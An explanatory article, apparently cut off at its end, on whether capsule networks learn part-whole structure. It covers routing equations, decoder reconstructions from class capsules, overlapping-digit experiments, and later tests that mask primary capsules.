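# Reconstruction from a few capsule network units as a test of learned part-whole structure

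## Capsule networks and the claim that they represent parts and wholes

Reconstruction from a few units tests whether a capsule network, a kind of neural network for recognising images, has learned to represent objects as wholes made of parts. The test uses a decoder, a second network that has learned to redraw the input image from the outputs of the capsule network's units. The experimenter sets all but a few of these outputs to zero, runs the decoder on the remainder, and examines which features of the input image appear in the result.

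A capsule is a group of neurons whose joint output is meant to indicate whether one kind of entity is present in an image and what its properties are. The entity can be a whole object, such as a face or a handwritten digit, or a part of one. Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators introduced the idea in 2011 with the transforming auto-encoder. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) presented the first complete system.

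Capsules are meant to address a weakness of convolutional networks, which dominated object recognition at the time. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detectors at every position in the image, so it can detect a feature anywhere after learning it in one place. Rotation, changes of size and other changes of viewpoint are harder to handle. Sabour and colleagues argue that they require either more detectors or a larger training set, and that either would have to grow exponentially with the number of ways the view can vary. When the viewpoint changes, the pixels of a face change in complicated ways, but the nose keeps its place relative to the rest of the face. A network that stored this relation once could use it from every angle.

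The idea of storing part-whole relations in a network's weights predates capsule networks. *Learning to Parse Images* (Hinton, Ghahramani and Teh, 1999) describes an earlier model by Zemel, Mozer and Hinton in which neuron activities represent whatever depends on viewpoint and connection weights represent the fixed relation between a rigid object and its parts. Capsule networks keep this division. Sabour's doctoral thesis, *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025), describes it as their main advantage because, if the network has learned how parts relate to wholes, the weights remain valid when a new viewpoint changes the activities.

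### From parts to a parse tree

Take a handwritten 9, which consists of a loop with a stem hanging from its right side. In a capsule network that works as its designers intend, one capsule in a lower layer becomes active for the loop and another for the stem. The output of each includes a pose, that is, the entity's position, size and orientation relative to the viewer. (Sabour and colleagues use the wider term "instantiation parameters", which also covers deformation, texture, hue and the like.)

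If the loop is part of a 9, its pose determines the position, size and slant of the 9. The network predicts these by multiplying the loop capsule's output by a learned matrix. The product is the loop capsule's vote for the "9" capsule in the layer above. The stem capsule's vote for the same "9" capsule is computed with a different matrix. If the two votes agree, there is probably a 9, because votes from two unrelated marks would seldom match in many dimensions at once.

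The loop could also belong to a 6 or an 8, so the network computes a vote for each. A coupling coefficient, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of a lower capsule's vote goes to a given higher capsule. Routing is the procedure that sets these coefficients for each image, usually by raising them for votes that agree. Afterwards, the active capsules and the strong couplings between them should form a tree with the 9 at the top and the loop and the stem beneath it. This is called the parse tree, after the diagrams that show how a sentence divides into phrases and words.

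### The network of 2017

Sabour and colleagues built their main network for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. The network has three layers.

The bottom layer is an ordinary convolutional layer with 256 filters, each 9 × 9 pixels, that slide over the image one pixel at a time. At each position, a filter outputs a number for how well the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern, with negative values set to zero. The result is 256 maps of 20 × 20 numbers.

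The next layer holds the primary capsules, which are the lowest capsules in the network and should represent parts. Another set of 9 × 9 filters, moving in steps of two, takes all 256 maps as input and produces a 6 × 6 grid. Each grid position has 32 primary capsules, one of each type, for a total of 32 × 6 × 6 = 1,152 capsules with 8 numbers each. Capsules of the same type share filters across the grid, so a type that detects loops at one position detects them at every position. The position of an active capsule gives the part's rough location, and its eight numbers must encode everything else about the part.

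The top layer has 10 class capsules of 16 numbers, one capsule for each digit. Sabour and colleagues call them digit capsules. Each of the 1,152 primary capsules has its own 16 × 8 matrix for each of the 10 class capsules, which gives 11,520 votes per image. The length of a class capsule's output vector, which always lies between 0 and 1, serves as the probability that its digit is present.

A primary capsule takes input from a 9 × 9 block of positions in the layer below, and each position covers 9 × 9 pixels, so the capsule's input is a patch of 17 × 17 pixels. This patch is more than a third of the image, and an MNIST digit fits into a 20 × 20 box. A primary capsule may therefore respond to most of a digit at once, and nothing in the design confines it to a single stroke. Of the 6.8 million weights in the network without its decoder, about 5.3 million are in the filters that produce the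 primary capsules, and about 1.5 million are in the matrices meant to hold the relations between parts and wholes.

Routing takes place only between the primary capsules and the class capsules. The convolutional layer below outputs single numbers, which have no direction for votes to agree on, so the network computes the primary capsules without comparing votes. Sabour and colleagues liken activating the primary capsules to running a graphics program backwards. They call this a very different computation from piecing parts together, which is what they designed capsules to do. They rely on training for the network to find good parts.

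The training signal names digits and never parts. For each class $k$ the network incurs the loss

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\; 0.9 - \|\mathbf{v}_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1 - T_k)\max(0,\; \|\mathbf{v}_k\| - 0.1)^2$$

where $\mathbf{v}_k$ is the output of the class capsule and $T_k$ is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 if it is not. Training thus pushes the length of the right capsule above 0.9 and the lengths of the others below 0.1. A decoder that redraws the digit from the correct class capsule adds a second, much smaller loss.

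### The routing equations and a worked update

Write $\mathbf{u}_i$ for the output of lower capsule $i$ and $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$ for the learned matrix between it and higher capsule $j$. The vote of $i$ for $j$, and the total input to $j$, are

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i, \qquad \mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$$

with $c_{ij}$ as the coupling coefficient. The total input can have any length, and a "squashing" function brings it below 1 while keeping its direction:

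$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{s}_j\|}{1+\|\mathbf{s}_j\|^2}\;\mathbf{s}_j$$

An input of length $x$ thus comes out with length $x^2/(1+x^2)$: 0.1 becomes about 0.01, 1 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes 0.9. The coupling coefficients come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

The numbers $b_{ij}$ start at zero for every image, so at first each lower capsule divides its vote equally among all possible parents. Then the network computes the outputs $\mathbf{v}_j$, takes the scalar product of each vote with the output of the capsule it is for, and adds the result to $b_{ij}$:

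$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$$

When a capsule's vote for a parent points the same way as the emerging consensus, the capsule's coupling to that parent increases. Its couplings to the other parents fall because all its couplings must add up to 1.

A small invented example illustrates the procedure. It has three lower capsules, for a loop, a stem and a stray mark, and two possible parents, "9" and "6". Each vote has two numbers instead of sixteen, and all couplings start at 0.5.

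| Lower capsule | Vote for "9" | Vote for "6" | Agreement with "9" | Agreement with "6" | New coupling to "9" | New coupling to "6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Stem | (2, 1) | (0, −2) | 1.6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Stray mark | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The votes for "9" add up to (4, 0), and half of that is (2, 0). Its squared length is 4, so squashing gives it a length of 4/5, and the output of the "9" capsule is (0.8, 0). Among the votes for "6", those of the loop and the stem cancel, leaving (0.5, 0), which squashing reduces to (0.2, 0). The agreements in the table are the scalar products of the votes with these two outputs. The softmax of 1.6 and 0 gives the loop a new coupling to "9" of $e^{1.6}/(e^{1.6}+1) = 0.83$.

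The network recomputes both outputs with the new couplings. The length of the "9" capsule rises from 0.80 to 0.92, and the length of the "6" capsule rises from 0.20 to 0.23. After one more update, the couplings from the loop and the stem to "9" would be about 0.97.

The stray mark belongs to neither digit, but its couplings must add up to 1, so its vote has to go somewhere. Sabour and colleagues met the same difficulty with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with cluttered backgrounds, and found that adding a "none of the above" option to the softmax helped. The mark also ends up coupled more strongly to "6", but only because the "6" output it agrees with consists of nothing but its own vote. A coupling above the even share therefore doesn't prove that several parts have agreed.

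Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds. After 500 epochs of training on MNIST (passes through the training images), they found that the second round changed the numbers $b_{ij}$ by 0.007 on average and the fifth by about 0.00001, which they interpret as convergence. A change of 0.007 also has little effect on the output of a softmax, although this is an average over many pairs of capsules, and a few pairs could change much more.

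### Matrix capsules

A year later, the same three researchers replaced most of this design. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) identify three faults in the earlier version. First, the length of the output vector also had to represent a probability. This required the squashing function, which prevents the routing from minimising any sensible quantity. Second, agreement was measured by the cosine of the angle between vectors, which cannot exceed 1 and so barely distinguishes a good match from a very good one. (The 2017 equations actually use the scalar product, which also depends on the vectors' lengths.) Third, representing a pose as a vector of $n$ numbers required transformation matrices with $n^2$ entries.

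A matrix capsule has two separate outputs, a 4 × 4 matrix $\mathbf{M}$ for the pose and an activation $a$ between 0 and 1 for the probability that the entity is present. Each vote is the product of two 4 × 4 matrices, $\mathbf{V}_{ij} = \mathbf{M}_i\mathbf{W}_{ij}$, so it needs only 16 weights, whereas mapping one 16-number vector to another would need 256.

The 4 × 4 format comes from computer graphics, where such matrices describe an object's position and orientation. Suppose the pose of a part is always the pose of the whole times a fixed matrix, $\mathbf{M}_i = \mathbf{M}_j\mathbf{R}_{ij}$. If the network learns the inverse, $\mathbf{W}_{ij} = \mathbf{R}_{ij}^{-1}$, every part votes for exactly $\mathbf{M}_j$. When the viewer moves, all poses are multiplied from the left by the same matrix $\mathbf{G}$, so each part votes for $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{M}_j$ and the votes agree as well as before.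 This argument assumes that the matrices contain true poses, but their sixteen numbers could encode something else. Hinton and colleagues write only that the matrices "could learn to represent" poses and part-whole relationships.

Routing becomes a search for clusters, using a version of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure for dividing data points among several bell-shaped clouds, or Gaussians. Each higher capsule is one Gaussian, and the votes are the points. The coupling coefficient is the share of lower capsule $i$ that goes to higher capsule $j$. Hinton and colleagues call it an assignment probability and write it as $r_{ij}$. The shares start out equal, and the procedure then alternates between two steps.

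In the first step each higher capsule fits its Gaussian to the votes it currently receives, with each vote weighted by its share and by the activation of the lower capsule. The mean $\mu_j$ becomes the pose of the higher capsule. The spread $\sigma_j^h$ in each of the sixteen dimensions $h$ determines whether the capsule switches on:

$$\text{cost}_j^h = \left(\beta_u + \log \sigma_j^h\right)\sum_i r_{ij}, \qquad a_j = \text{logistic}\Big(\lambda\big(\beta_a - \sum_h \text{cost}_j^h\big)\Big)$$

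The logistic function maps any number to between 0 and 1. The network learns $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$, while $\lambda$ rises on a fixed schedule. When the votes lie close together, their spread is small and its logarithm is strongly negative, which lowers the cost and activates the capsule. The capsule stays inactive if the votes are scattered. In the second step, each lower capsule redistributes its shares in proportion to $a_j\,p_j(\mathbf{V}_{ij})$, where $p_j$ is the density of the Gaussian at the vote. Three rounds are usually enough.

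This network is also deeper than the 2017 one. It has an initial convolutional layer, followed by primary capsules of 32 types, two more layers with 32 capsule types each, and the class capsules. Routing runs between every pair of neighbouring capsule layers, so a parse tree could have four levels instead of two.

Hinton and colleagues tested the capsule network mainly on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toy animals, people, planes, trucks and cars from many angles. The error rate fell from 9.7% with one round of routing to 2.2% with two and 1.8% with three, then rose to 3.9% with five. In a separate experiment, they trained the capsule network and a convolutional network on a narrow range of camera directions. They stopped training the capsule network when its error rate on those directions matched the convolutional network's 3.7%, then tested both on unfamiliar directions. The capsule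 network's error rate was 13.5% and the convolutional network's was 20%. This is the result expected from the argument about viewpoint. It is some evidence that the capsule network had learned spatial relations that carry over to new viewpoints, but it does not show whether those relations were between recognisable parts.

The matrix capsule network had no decoder, so applying the reconstruction test to it requires adding one. Hinton and colleagues trained the network only with a "spread loss", which penalises any wrong class whose activation comes within a margin of the right class's activation, and they report no reconstructions. In *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas added a decoder modelled on the 2017 design and trained it together with the network on MNIST. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower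 with the decoder (97% against 98%). When they altered single entries of a class capsule's pose matrix, the redrawn digit changed in features such as the curve of a 7's top line or the opening at the top of a 4. They conclude that the entries describe how a digit is configured and are not necessarily a pose in the physical sense.

### The parse-tree claim

Both networks address a difficulty in representing parts and wholes with a neural network. A conventional program that analyses a picture can set aside a piece of memory for each object and part it finds, and link them with pointers that differ from picture to picture. A neural network has the same neurons and connections whatever the picture shows, and as Hinton (2021) points out in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, it cannot assign a new group of neurons to each new object or part. *Learning to Parse Images*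 had already concluded that the built-in tree in an older family of image models cannot be a parse tree, because it is the same for every image.

Capsule networks avoid this problem by having all their capsules in place in advance. Each type of part has its own capsule in each region of the image. An image activates a few of these capsules, and routing selects the relevant connections between them. Sabour and colleagues write that the parse tree is carved from the fixed network "like a sculpture is carved from a rock". Each active capsule is a node in the tree, and routing assigns it one parent in the layer above. They say that, at the higher levels, this process solves the problem of assigning parts to wholes.

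This passage in the paper states an assumption about how vision works and describes what the design is for. The experiments measure other things, mostly accuracy. On affNIST, a set of slightly rotated, sheared and rescaled digits, a capsule network trained only on shifted digits scored 79% and a comparable convolutional network scored 66%. On pairs of overlapping digits, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for the convolutional network. These are respectable results for a new design, but a network might achieve them without any parse tree.

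A comparison in the same paper shows that a capsule network can classify digits accurately without building a part-whole tree for each image. With a single round of routing, the numbers $b_{ij}$ are still zero when the network computes its answer, so every primary capsule divides its vote equally among the ten digits in every image, and no image-specific tree can form. The network still had only 0.29% errors on MNIST, against 0.25% with three rounds. Without the additional decoder loss, the figures were 0.34% and 0.35%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Sabour also notes in her thesis that even one iteration reached state-of-the-art classification. More routing did help with overlapping digits (7.5% errors with one round, 5.2% with three), and it helped a great deal on smallNORB, but accuracy alone cannot show whether it helped by assigning parts to wholes.

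Later researchers made the claim testable. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) break it into two assumptions: that active capsules represent visual entities independently of viewpoint, and that the coupling coefficients represent part-whole relations specific to the image. Their experiments on the 2017 design led them to reject both. In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) divide the task into inferring a set of parts from the image and then inferring a set of wholes from the parts. They know of no empirical evidence that capsule models learn to do this efficiently.

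### Four criteria for part-whole structure

A representation has part-whole structure if it meets four requirements drawn from these formulations and the original design: part identity, image-specific assignment, spatial relation and reuse. Handwritten digits illustrate these requirements well because the same few loops and strokes make up all ten digits.

Part identity means that a unit responds to the same part in different wholes. A 9 has a loop at the top, a 6 has one at the bottom, and an 8 has both. A capsule type that represents loops should be active for all three digits, at the grid positions where the loops are, and inactive for a 1 or a 7. The comparison has to be between types rather than single capsules because the 2017 network has a separate copy of each type at every grid position. A capsule that is active only for 9s fails the criterion even if the loop activates it, because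 it then represents the identity of the whole. A primary capsule could easily end up this way because its input patch is 17 × 17 pixels. A part may also have no unit of its own. Sabour and colleagues found that individual numbers inside the class capsule for "6" controlled the size of the loop and the length of the ascender, so the network can hold information about a part entirely within the capsule for the whole.

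Image-specific assignment means that the couplings depend on the image. The upper loop of an 8 and the loop of a 9 can look exactly alike and occupy the same spot. If they activate the same capsule, that capsule should be coupled to "8" in one image and to "9" in the other, depending on whether the rest of the figure is a second loop or a plain stem. A coupling that hardly varies from image to image amounts to an ordinary fixed connection. The network with one round of routing fails most clearly, since all its couplings are 0.1. A subtler failure would be a loop capsule whose vote always goes mainly to "9", whatever else the image contains.

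Spatial relation means that votes agree only when the parts are properly arranged. Moving the stem of a 9 to the upper left, so that it rises from the loop instead of hanging from it, keeps the same parts but makes the figure closer to a 6. If the stem is a centimetre to the side, the figure is not a digit. In a network with the right matrices, the loop and the moved stem predict 9s in different places, so the votes disagree and the "9" capsule stays off. A network could instead produce a 9 from any loop and any stem, however they are arranged. This is plausible, since work cited in Sabour's thesis shows that deep networks do well on recognition with unordered collections of local features. The criterion is independent of the previous one, because a network with all its couplings fixed at 0.1 can still have votes that add up when the parts are in place and cancel when they are not.

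Reuse means that the network recognises known parts in new combinations. Suppose every 7 in the training images is plain, and the test images include the continental 7, which has a short bar through the stem. The training images do contain this bar, but only in the 4. A network that reuses its parts should activate the same capsules for the top line and the stem as in a plain 7, and the same capsule for the bar as in a 4, although the three parts never appeared together in training. Part identity concerns only wholes from the training set. A network could pass a test of part identity by learning separately, for each familiar digit, which capsule its loop should activate, and still fail on a new figure. Much of the practical appeal of part-whole structure depends on reuse, because the network would not have to learn each new combination from scratch.

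Hinton came to argue that the way capsules store knowledge makes it hard both to identify parts and to reuse what is learned about them. Each capsule belongs to one type of part, so someone or something has to decide what counts as one type. In his example, if a single capsule covers both car headlights and eyes, its activity no longer indicates whether the whole is a car or a face. If each has its own capsule, the network cannot use the fact that the two relate to their wholes in similar ways. Hinton calls this the fundamental weakness of capsules, and it was one reason he proposed GLOM, a different architecture in which parts have no dedicated units. The same problem arises on a small scale with digits. The loop of a 6 and the loop of a 9 are the same shape, but a network that has to tell the two digits apart, with no reward for recognising loops as such, has some incentive to give them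 separate capsules. Others suspect a problem in the routing itself. *Modern GLOM* (Modi and Rawat, 2026), a speculative preprint without quantitative results, argues that routing assignments grow noisier with each layer.

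## Reconstruction from a single class capsule

Sabour and colleagues added a decoder to their 2017 network as a training aid. The margin loss used for classification depends only on the length of a class capsule's output, so without the decoder the capsule's sixteen numbers could point in the same direction for every 9 in the training set. A decoder can redraw a particular 9 only if those numbers also specify its size, slant and stroke thickness. The decoder worked from one class capsule at a time, with the other nine masked, which makes its pictures the first restricted reconstructions from this kind of network.

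### The decoder and its loss

The ten class capsules output 160 numbers. During training, the mask sets the 144 numbers from the nine wrong classes to zero and leaves the correct capsule unchanged, even if another capsule is longer. The result passes through three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The first layer has 512 units and the second has 1,024, and both set negative values to zero. The third has 784 units, one for each pixel, and a logistic function keeps their outputs between 0 and 1.

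Each layer has one weight per connection and one additional number, a bias, per unit. The decoder therefore has

$$(160 \cdot 512 + 512) + (512 \cdot 1024 + 1024) + (1024 \cdot 784 + 784) = 1{,}411{,}344$$

parameters, or about 1.4 million. This agrees with the totals that Sabour and colleagues give for the whole network, 8.2 million with the decoder and 6.8 million without it. The decoder is thus almost as large as the full set of matrices between the primary capsules and the class capsules. The sixteen numbers that survive the mask also occupy a different place in the list for each digit, so each digit has its own weights in the decoder's first layer. The decoder receives the class of the digit along with its description.

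The network's total loss for an image with pixel values $x_p$ and reconstructed values $\hat{x}_p$ is

$$L = \sum_k L_k + 0.0005 \sum_{p=1}^{784} (x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2$$

where $L_k$ is the margin loss for class $k$. The small weight prevents the second term from dominating the first. Mazzia, Salvetti and Chiaberge (2021), in *Efficient-CapsNet*, use the mean squared error per pixel in place of the sum, and the equivalent weight is then 0.0005 × 784 = 0.392. As an illustration, a mean squared error of 0.03 would add about 0.012 to the loss, the same amount as the margin loss for a correct capsule of length 0.79.

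The decoder term can still have a large effect, because the margin loss is exactly zero once the correct capsule is longer than 0.9 and the others are shorter than 0.1. For an image classified this confidently, only the reconstruction loss is left to reduce. In *Sparse Unsupervised Capsules Generalize Better*, Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo (2018) describe the mask as training a single winning capsule to represent the input.

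After training, the experimenter can choose which capsule to keep. Sabour and colleagues' sample reconstructions preserve many details of the handwriting and smooth out the noise. In one example, the network classified a 5 as a 3. The decoder drew a 5 from the "5" capsule and a 3 from the "3" capsule, which they think explains why the network confused the two.

### The effect on error rates

Sabour and colleagues trained the network with and without the decoder loss, and with one or three rounds of routing. The MNIST figures for the capsule networks are averages over three training runs. The baselines are two convolutional networks, one for each task.

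| Network | Rounds of routing | Decoder loss | Errors on MNIST | Errors on overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline | none | no | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| Capsule network | 1 | no | 0.34% | not reported |
| Capsule network | 1 | yes | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| Capsule network | 3 | no | 0.35% | not reported |
| Capsule network | 3 | yes | 0.25% | 5.2% |

On MNIST, the decoder loss reduced test error with both one and three rounds of routing, and it helped more with three. With three rounds, the error fell from 0.35% to 0.25%, a difference of only ten images in a test set of 10,000. One reviewer of the paper by Sabour and colleagues considered MNIST saturated and called performance on it "a very limited metric".

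Later attempts to repeat the result agree only in part. Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, trained each version five times. The decoder loss reduced the error rate from 0.39% to 0.28% with routing, but made almost no difference without it (0.34% against 0.33%). Mazzia and colleagues, in *Efficient-CapsNet*, retrained the complete 2017 network and got 0.36%, no better than the original figure without a decoder. The two papers' error rates for the same network therefore differ by as much as the decoder was supposed to contribute. *Routing Towards Discriminative Power of Class Capsules* (2021), which proposes a different routing method, reports smaller classification errors without the reconstruction layers.

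For overlapping digits, the original table lacks the most important comparison, between capsule networks with and without a decoder, because both networks in that column had one. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) made this comparison in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*. Their capsule network classified 93.26% of the overlapping pairs correctly with the decoder loss and 90.17% without it. Keeping the decoder loss but turning off the routing lowered accuracy about as much, to 90.07%. The decoder loss therefore improved accuracy on this task by about three percentage points, which is large compared with the variation between runs.

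Sabour and colleagues say the decoder loss helps because it forces the class capsule to encode the pose. Punjabi and colleagues found some support for this when they ran every MNIST test image through their networks and measured how the outputs of the class capsules varied. Most of the variation lay along a few directions in the sixteen-dimensional space when networks were trained without the decoder loss, but it was spread over more directions when they were trained with it. The decoder loss affected this spread more than routing did.

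These results are weak evidence about parts, because an error rate measures only how often the labels are wrong. A richer description of the whole digit could improve the labels without describing its parts. Gu and colleagues also trained a decoder that received all ten class capsules unmasked, and accuracy on overlapping digits was practically the same, at 93.19%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on drawing the digit from one capsule. It doesn't depend on capsules either, since Mazzia and colleagues found that a decoder reduced the error rate of an ordinary convolutional network from 0.48% to 0.40%.

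The slightly distorted digits of affNIST are a better test of whether reconstruction affects part-whole structure, because stored relations between parts and wholes should carry over to a new slant or size. Gu and colleagues trained a simplified capsule network on undistorted digits, with and without its decoder. The network had no routing and used the same matrices for all primary capsules. Its accuracy on affNIST was 93.49% without the decoder and 93.55% with it. With an unmasked decoder, accuracy was slightly higher, at 95.09%.

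### Changing one number at a time

The decoder can also help show what the sixteen numbers of a class capsule represent. Sabour and colleagues ran a digit through the network and kept the output of the correct class capsule. They changed one of its numbers in steps of 0.05, from 0.25 below its original value to 0.25 above, and had the decoder draw each of the eleven versions. These changes are substantial, because if a vector of length 1 is spread evenly over sixteen numbers, each number has a size of only 0.25.

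In almost every class capsule, one of the sixteen dimensions controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled a combination of global properties, such as scale together with stroke thickness. A third group changed only a piece of the digit, such as the loop or the ascender of the 6, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that these dimensions represent variation in a localized part. They show six rows of pictures but don't report how many of the 160 dimensions have such clear effects.

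The experiment is good evidence that a class capsule holds a detailed description of its digit that the decoder can use. It is less clear whether a number that changes the loop of a 6 represents a part. People vary the size of the loop and the length of the ascender fairly independently, so a network that has to compress thousands of handwritten 6s into sixteen numbers could use one of them for loop size even if no lower capsule detects loops. The number also belongs to the "6" capsule alone. If the "8" capsule has a number for the size of its lower loop, nothing in the design connects the two numbers, and the network would have learned the same shape twice.

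Punjabi and colleagues object for a different reason. The decoder produces the pictures, so they think the 2017 experiment explored the decoder rather than the capsule network itself. They designed a version without a decoder. They enlarged and shrank a digit, such as a 7, by up to 40% and recorded how the output of its class capsule changed. They then calculated the principal components of these outputs, which are the directions along which the output varied most. Finally, they moved the original output along one of these directions and searched for an input image that would make the capsule network produce the altered output.

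The images they found changed in scale as intended, with some distortion, and the method also worked for vertical shifts and stroke thickness. Rotation mostly failed. When they tried to rotate a 2, only its tail turned in one direction and only its top in the other. They suspect that the training digits varied too little in orientation for the network to learn to represent it. They conclude that class capsules do encode the properties of a digit, but that a property may depend on several numbers changing together, whereas the 2017 pictures suggest that a single number controls a single property.

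Mazzia and colleagues measured something similar in the 2017 network, again without the decoder. They shifted test digits by up to five pixels and rotated them by up to 25 degrees. A single direction accounted for 84% of the variation in the class capsule's output under horizontal shifts, 80% under vertical shifts and 88% under rotation. The figures for random vectors were 26%, 26% and 13%. The class capsule thus encodes the digit's position and orientation almost linearly. These are properties of the whole digit, and the measurement doesn't cover the position of a part within it, such as a loop.

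The range of the changes also matters when comparing networks. Gu and colleagues found that pictures from ordinary convolutional networks barely changed within ±0.2, and they widened the range to ±8 for those networks.

### Overlapping digits

The strongest result of the 2017 decoder experiments comes from images of two digits. Sabour and colleagues made each 36 × 36 pixel image by laying one MNIST digit over another of a different class, after shifting each by up to four pixels in each direction. The digits' bounding boxes overlap by 80% on average, so the strokes cross and merge. Pixel values are capped at 1, so a pixel covered by both digits may be no brighter than a pixel covered by one. The researchers generated 60 million such images for training and 10 million for testing, and they built the test images only from digits in the MNIST test set.

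During training, the decoder reconstructed the two digits separately. For each digit, the experimenters masked every class capsule except that digit's and used the digit's original image, from before the two were combined, as the target. At test time, they took the two longest class capsules as the network's answer and decoded them one at a time. They assigned every non-black pixel in each reconstruction to the digit it showed, so a pixel could belong to both digits.

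The reconstructions in the 2017 paper separate the two digits cleanly. Each picture shows one digit in its own place and handwriting, and together the two account for all the bright pixels of the input, including those where the digits overlap. The decoder had no access to the input image and drew each digit from a capsule of sixteen numbers. If each capsule had held a blurred description of the whole image, the decoder would have drawn traces of the second digit into the first. The results on overlapping digits are impressive, as another of the paper's reviewers said.

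Sabour and colleagues added a check. A sceptic could suppose that the decoder will find any requested digit somewhere in a tangle of strokes, the way people find faces in clouds. So they also kept the capsule of a digit that was neither in the image nor among the network's two answers. They show four such cases:

- a 7 requested from an image of a 5 and a 0
- a 2 requested from a 4 and a 3
- a 0 requested from a 1 and an 8
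- a 1 requested from a 7 and a 6

The decoder could not draw the absent digit. The 0 is the most interesting case because a loop of the 8 looks much like a small 0. Sabour and colleagues explain that the loop did not activate the "0" capsule because the "8" capsule had already accounted for it. Routing should do this by coupling the loop to the digit that the rest of the figure supports.

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) measured reconstruction quality rather than relying on selected examples. They wanted to detect images manipulated to fool the network, but first they reconstructed ordinary single MNIST digits from the correct class capsule and from the other nine, and compared each reconstruction with the input. The distance from the input was much smaller for the correct capsule, and the two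 distributions of distances differed starkly.

These results show that the capsule network divides an image between objects. It assigns pixels to one digit, the other or both, and doesn't use the same strokes to support a third digit that isn't there.

These reconstructions are weaker evidence for how the network does it. The margin loss trains the capsule of every absent digit to have a length below 0.1. When the experimenter keeps only such a capsule, the decoder receives sixteen numbers close to zero. This hardly ever happened during training, because the decoder always received the capsule of a digit in the image. We should therefore expect a poor drawing whatever the reason for the capsule's short length. Scaling the output of the "0" capsule to the length of the "8" capsule before decoding it could test whether the short length alone explains the poor drawing, but Sabour and colleagues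 report no such experiment. They also don't show the coupling coefficients for any of these images. The reviewer who admired the results had asked for an example of routing reducing the influence of a capsule whose prediction differs from the others, but the published paper plots only the average change in the numbers $b_{ij}$.

Routing is also unnecessary for recognising the two digits. Gu and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks in the 2017 comparisons used smaller filters than the capsule network. They built a convolutional network that matched the capsule network's filter size and had a similar number of parameters. It classified 97.11% of the overlapping pairs correctly, compared with 95.18% for the capsule network. This comparison covers only the labels, but it shows that high accuracy on overlapping digits need not come from assigning parts to wholes.

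### What the mask can select

The mask in all these experiments keeps the capsule for a whole digit, either "9" or "6". It acts after the network has added up the votes from the primary capsules, when the contributions of the individual parts are no longer separate.

A class capsule's output does not record which lower capsules produced it. In the invented example of the loop and the stem, the votes of three lower capsules for "9" added up to (4, 0), which gave the "9" capsule an output of (0.8, 0). If a single primary capsule that responds to complete 9s replaced those three and voted (4, 0) on its own, the output would again be (0.8, 0). The decoder would then draw the same picture, with a loop and a stem in the right places, although this second network has no unit for either. Each primary capsule in the 2017 network covers enough of the image to make such a whole-digit unit a realistic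 possibility.

Separating overlapping digits doesn't show that the network has learned part-whole structure either. A network of whole-digit detectors could separate a 9 from a 6, and draw nothing for an absent 7, if each detector didn't respond to the other digit's strokes. Training directly encouraged this separation by using the image of each digit as a target, but no target showed the loop of a 9 without its stem. The method also separates objects only by class. Two 7s in one image would have to share a capsule, so every composite contains two different digits.

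A test for parts would have to remove the loop's contribution and keep the stem's. Selecting among the ten class capsules cannot do this, so the test has to mask the layer below, where the votes are still separate.

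## Reconstruction from a few lower-level capsules

AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023), in *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*, applied the test to primary capsules, the units that should stand for parts. They kept ten of these capsules, set the others to zero, and checked whether the network could still classify and reconstruct the image. The journal *Neurocomputing* published the study in 2025, listing the same researchers as Tawalbeh and Oramas Mogrovejo. In 2026, Oramas and AL-Tawalbeh published *Visual Explanations for Capsule Networks* and a survey, *A taxonomy of interpretation and explanation methods for capsule network architectures*. According to the survey, researchers have paid more attention to the inner workings of capsule networks than to the reasons for individual predictions.

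The study covers two kinds of capsule network, each with three rounds of routing: the 2017 design, which uses dynamic routing, and a matrix capsule network, which uses EM routing. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas used the MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA datasets. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, and neighbouring digits often appear at the edges. CelebA contains about 202,000 photographs of faces, which the networks had to classify as male or female.

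### Choosing the units to keep

The selection begins in the convolutional layer. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas averaged each filter's output over all positions and ranked the filters by this average. They kept the top $k$ filters, set the output of the rest to zero, and measured accuracy on images held back from training. They repeated this with larger values of $k$ and chose the smallest $k$ that gave the highest accuracy. For the 2017 design, this was 35 of the 256 filters.

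They ranked the primary capsules by their coupling coefficients, in two ways:

- For the backward path, they ran the complete network on an image, noted the predicted class, and kept the $k$ capsules with the largest couplings to that class.
- For the forward path, they ignored the class. They ranked the couplings to all classes together, discarded those of 0.4 or less, and kept the $k$ capsules with the largest remaining couplings.

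Both paths use $k = 10$. The decoder still reads from the class capsules, so it receives no direct input from the ten remaining primary capsules.

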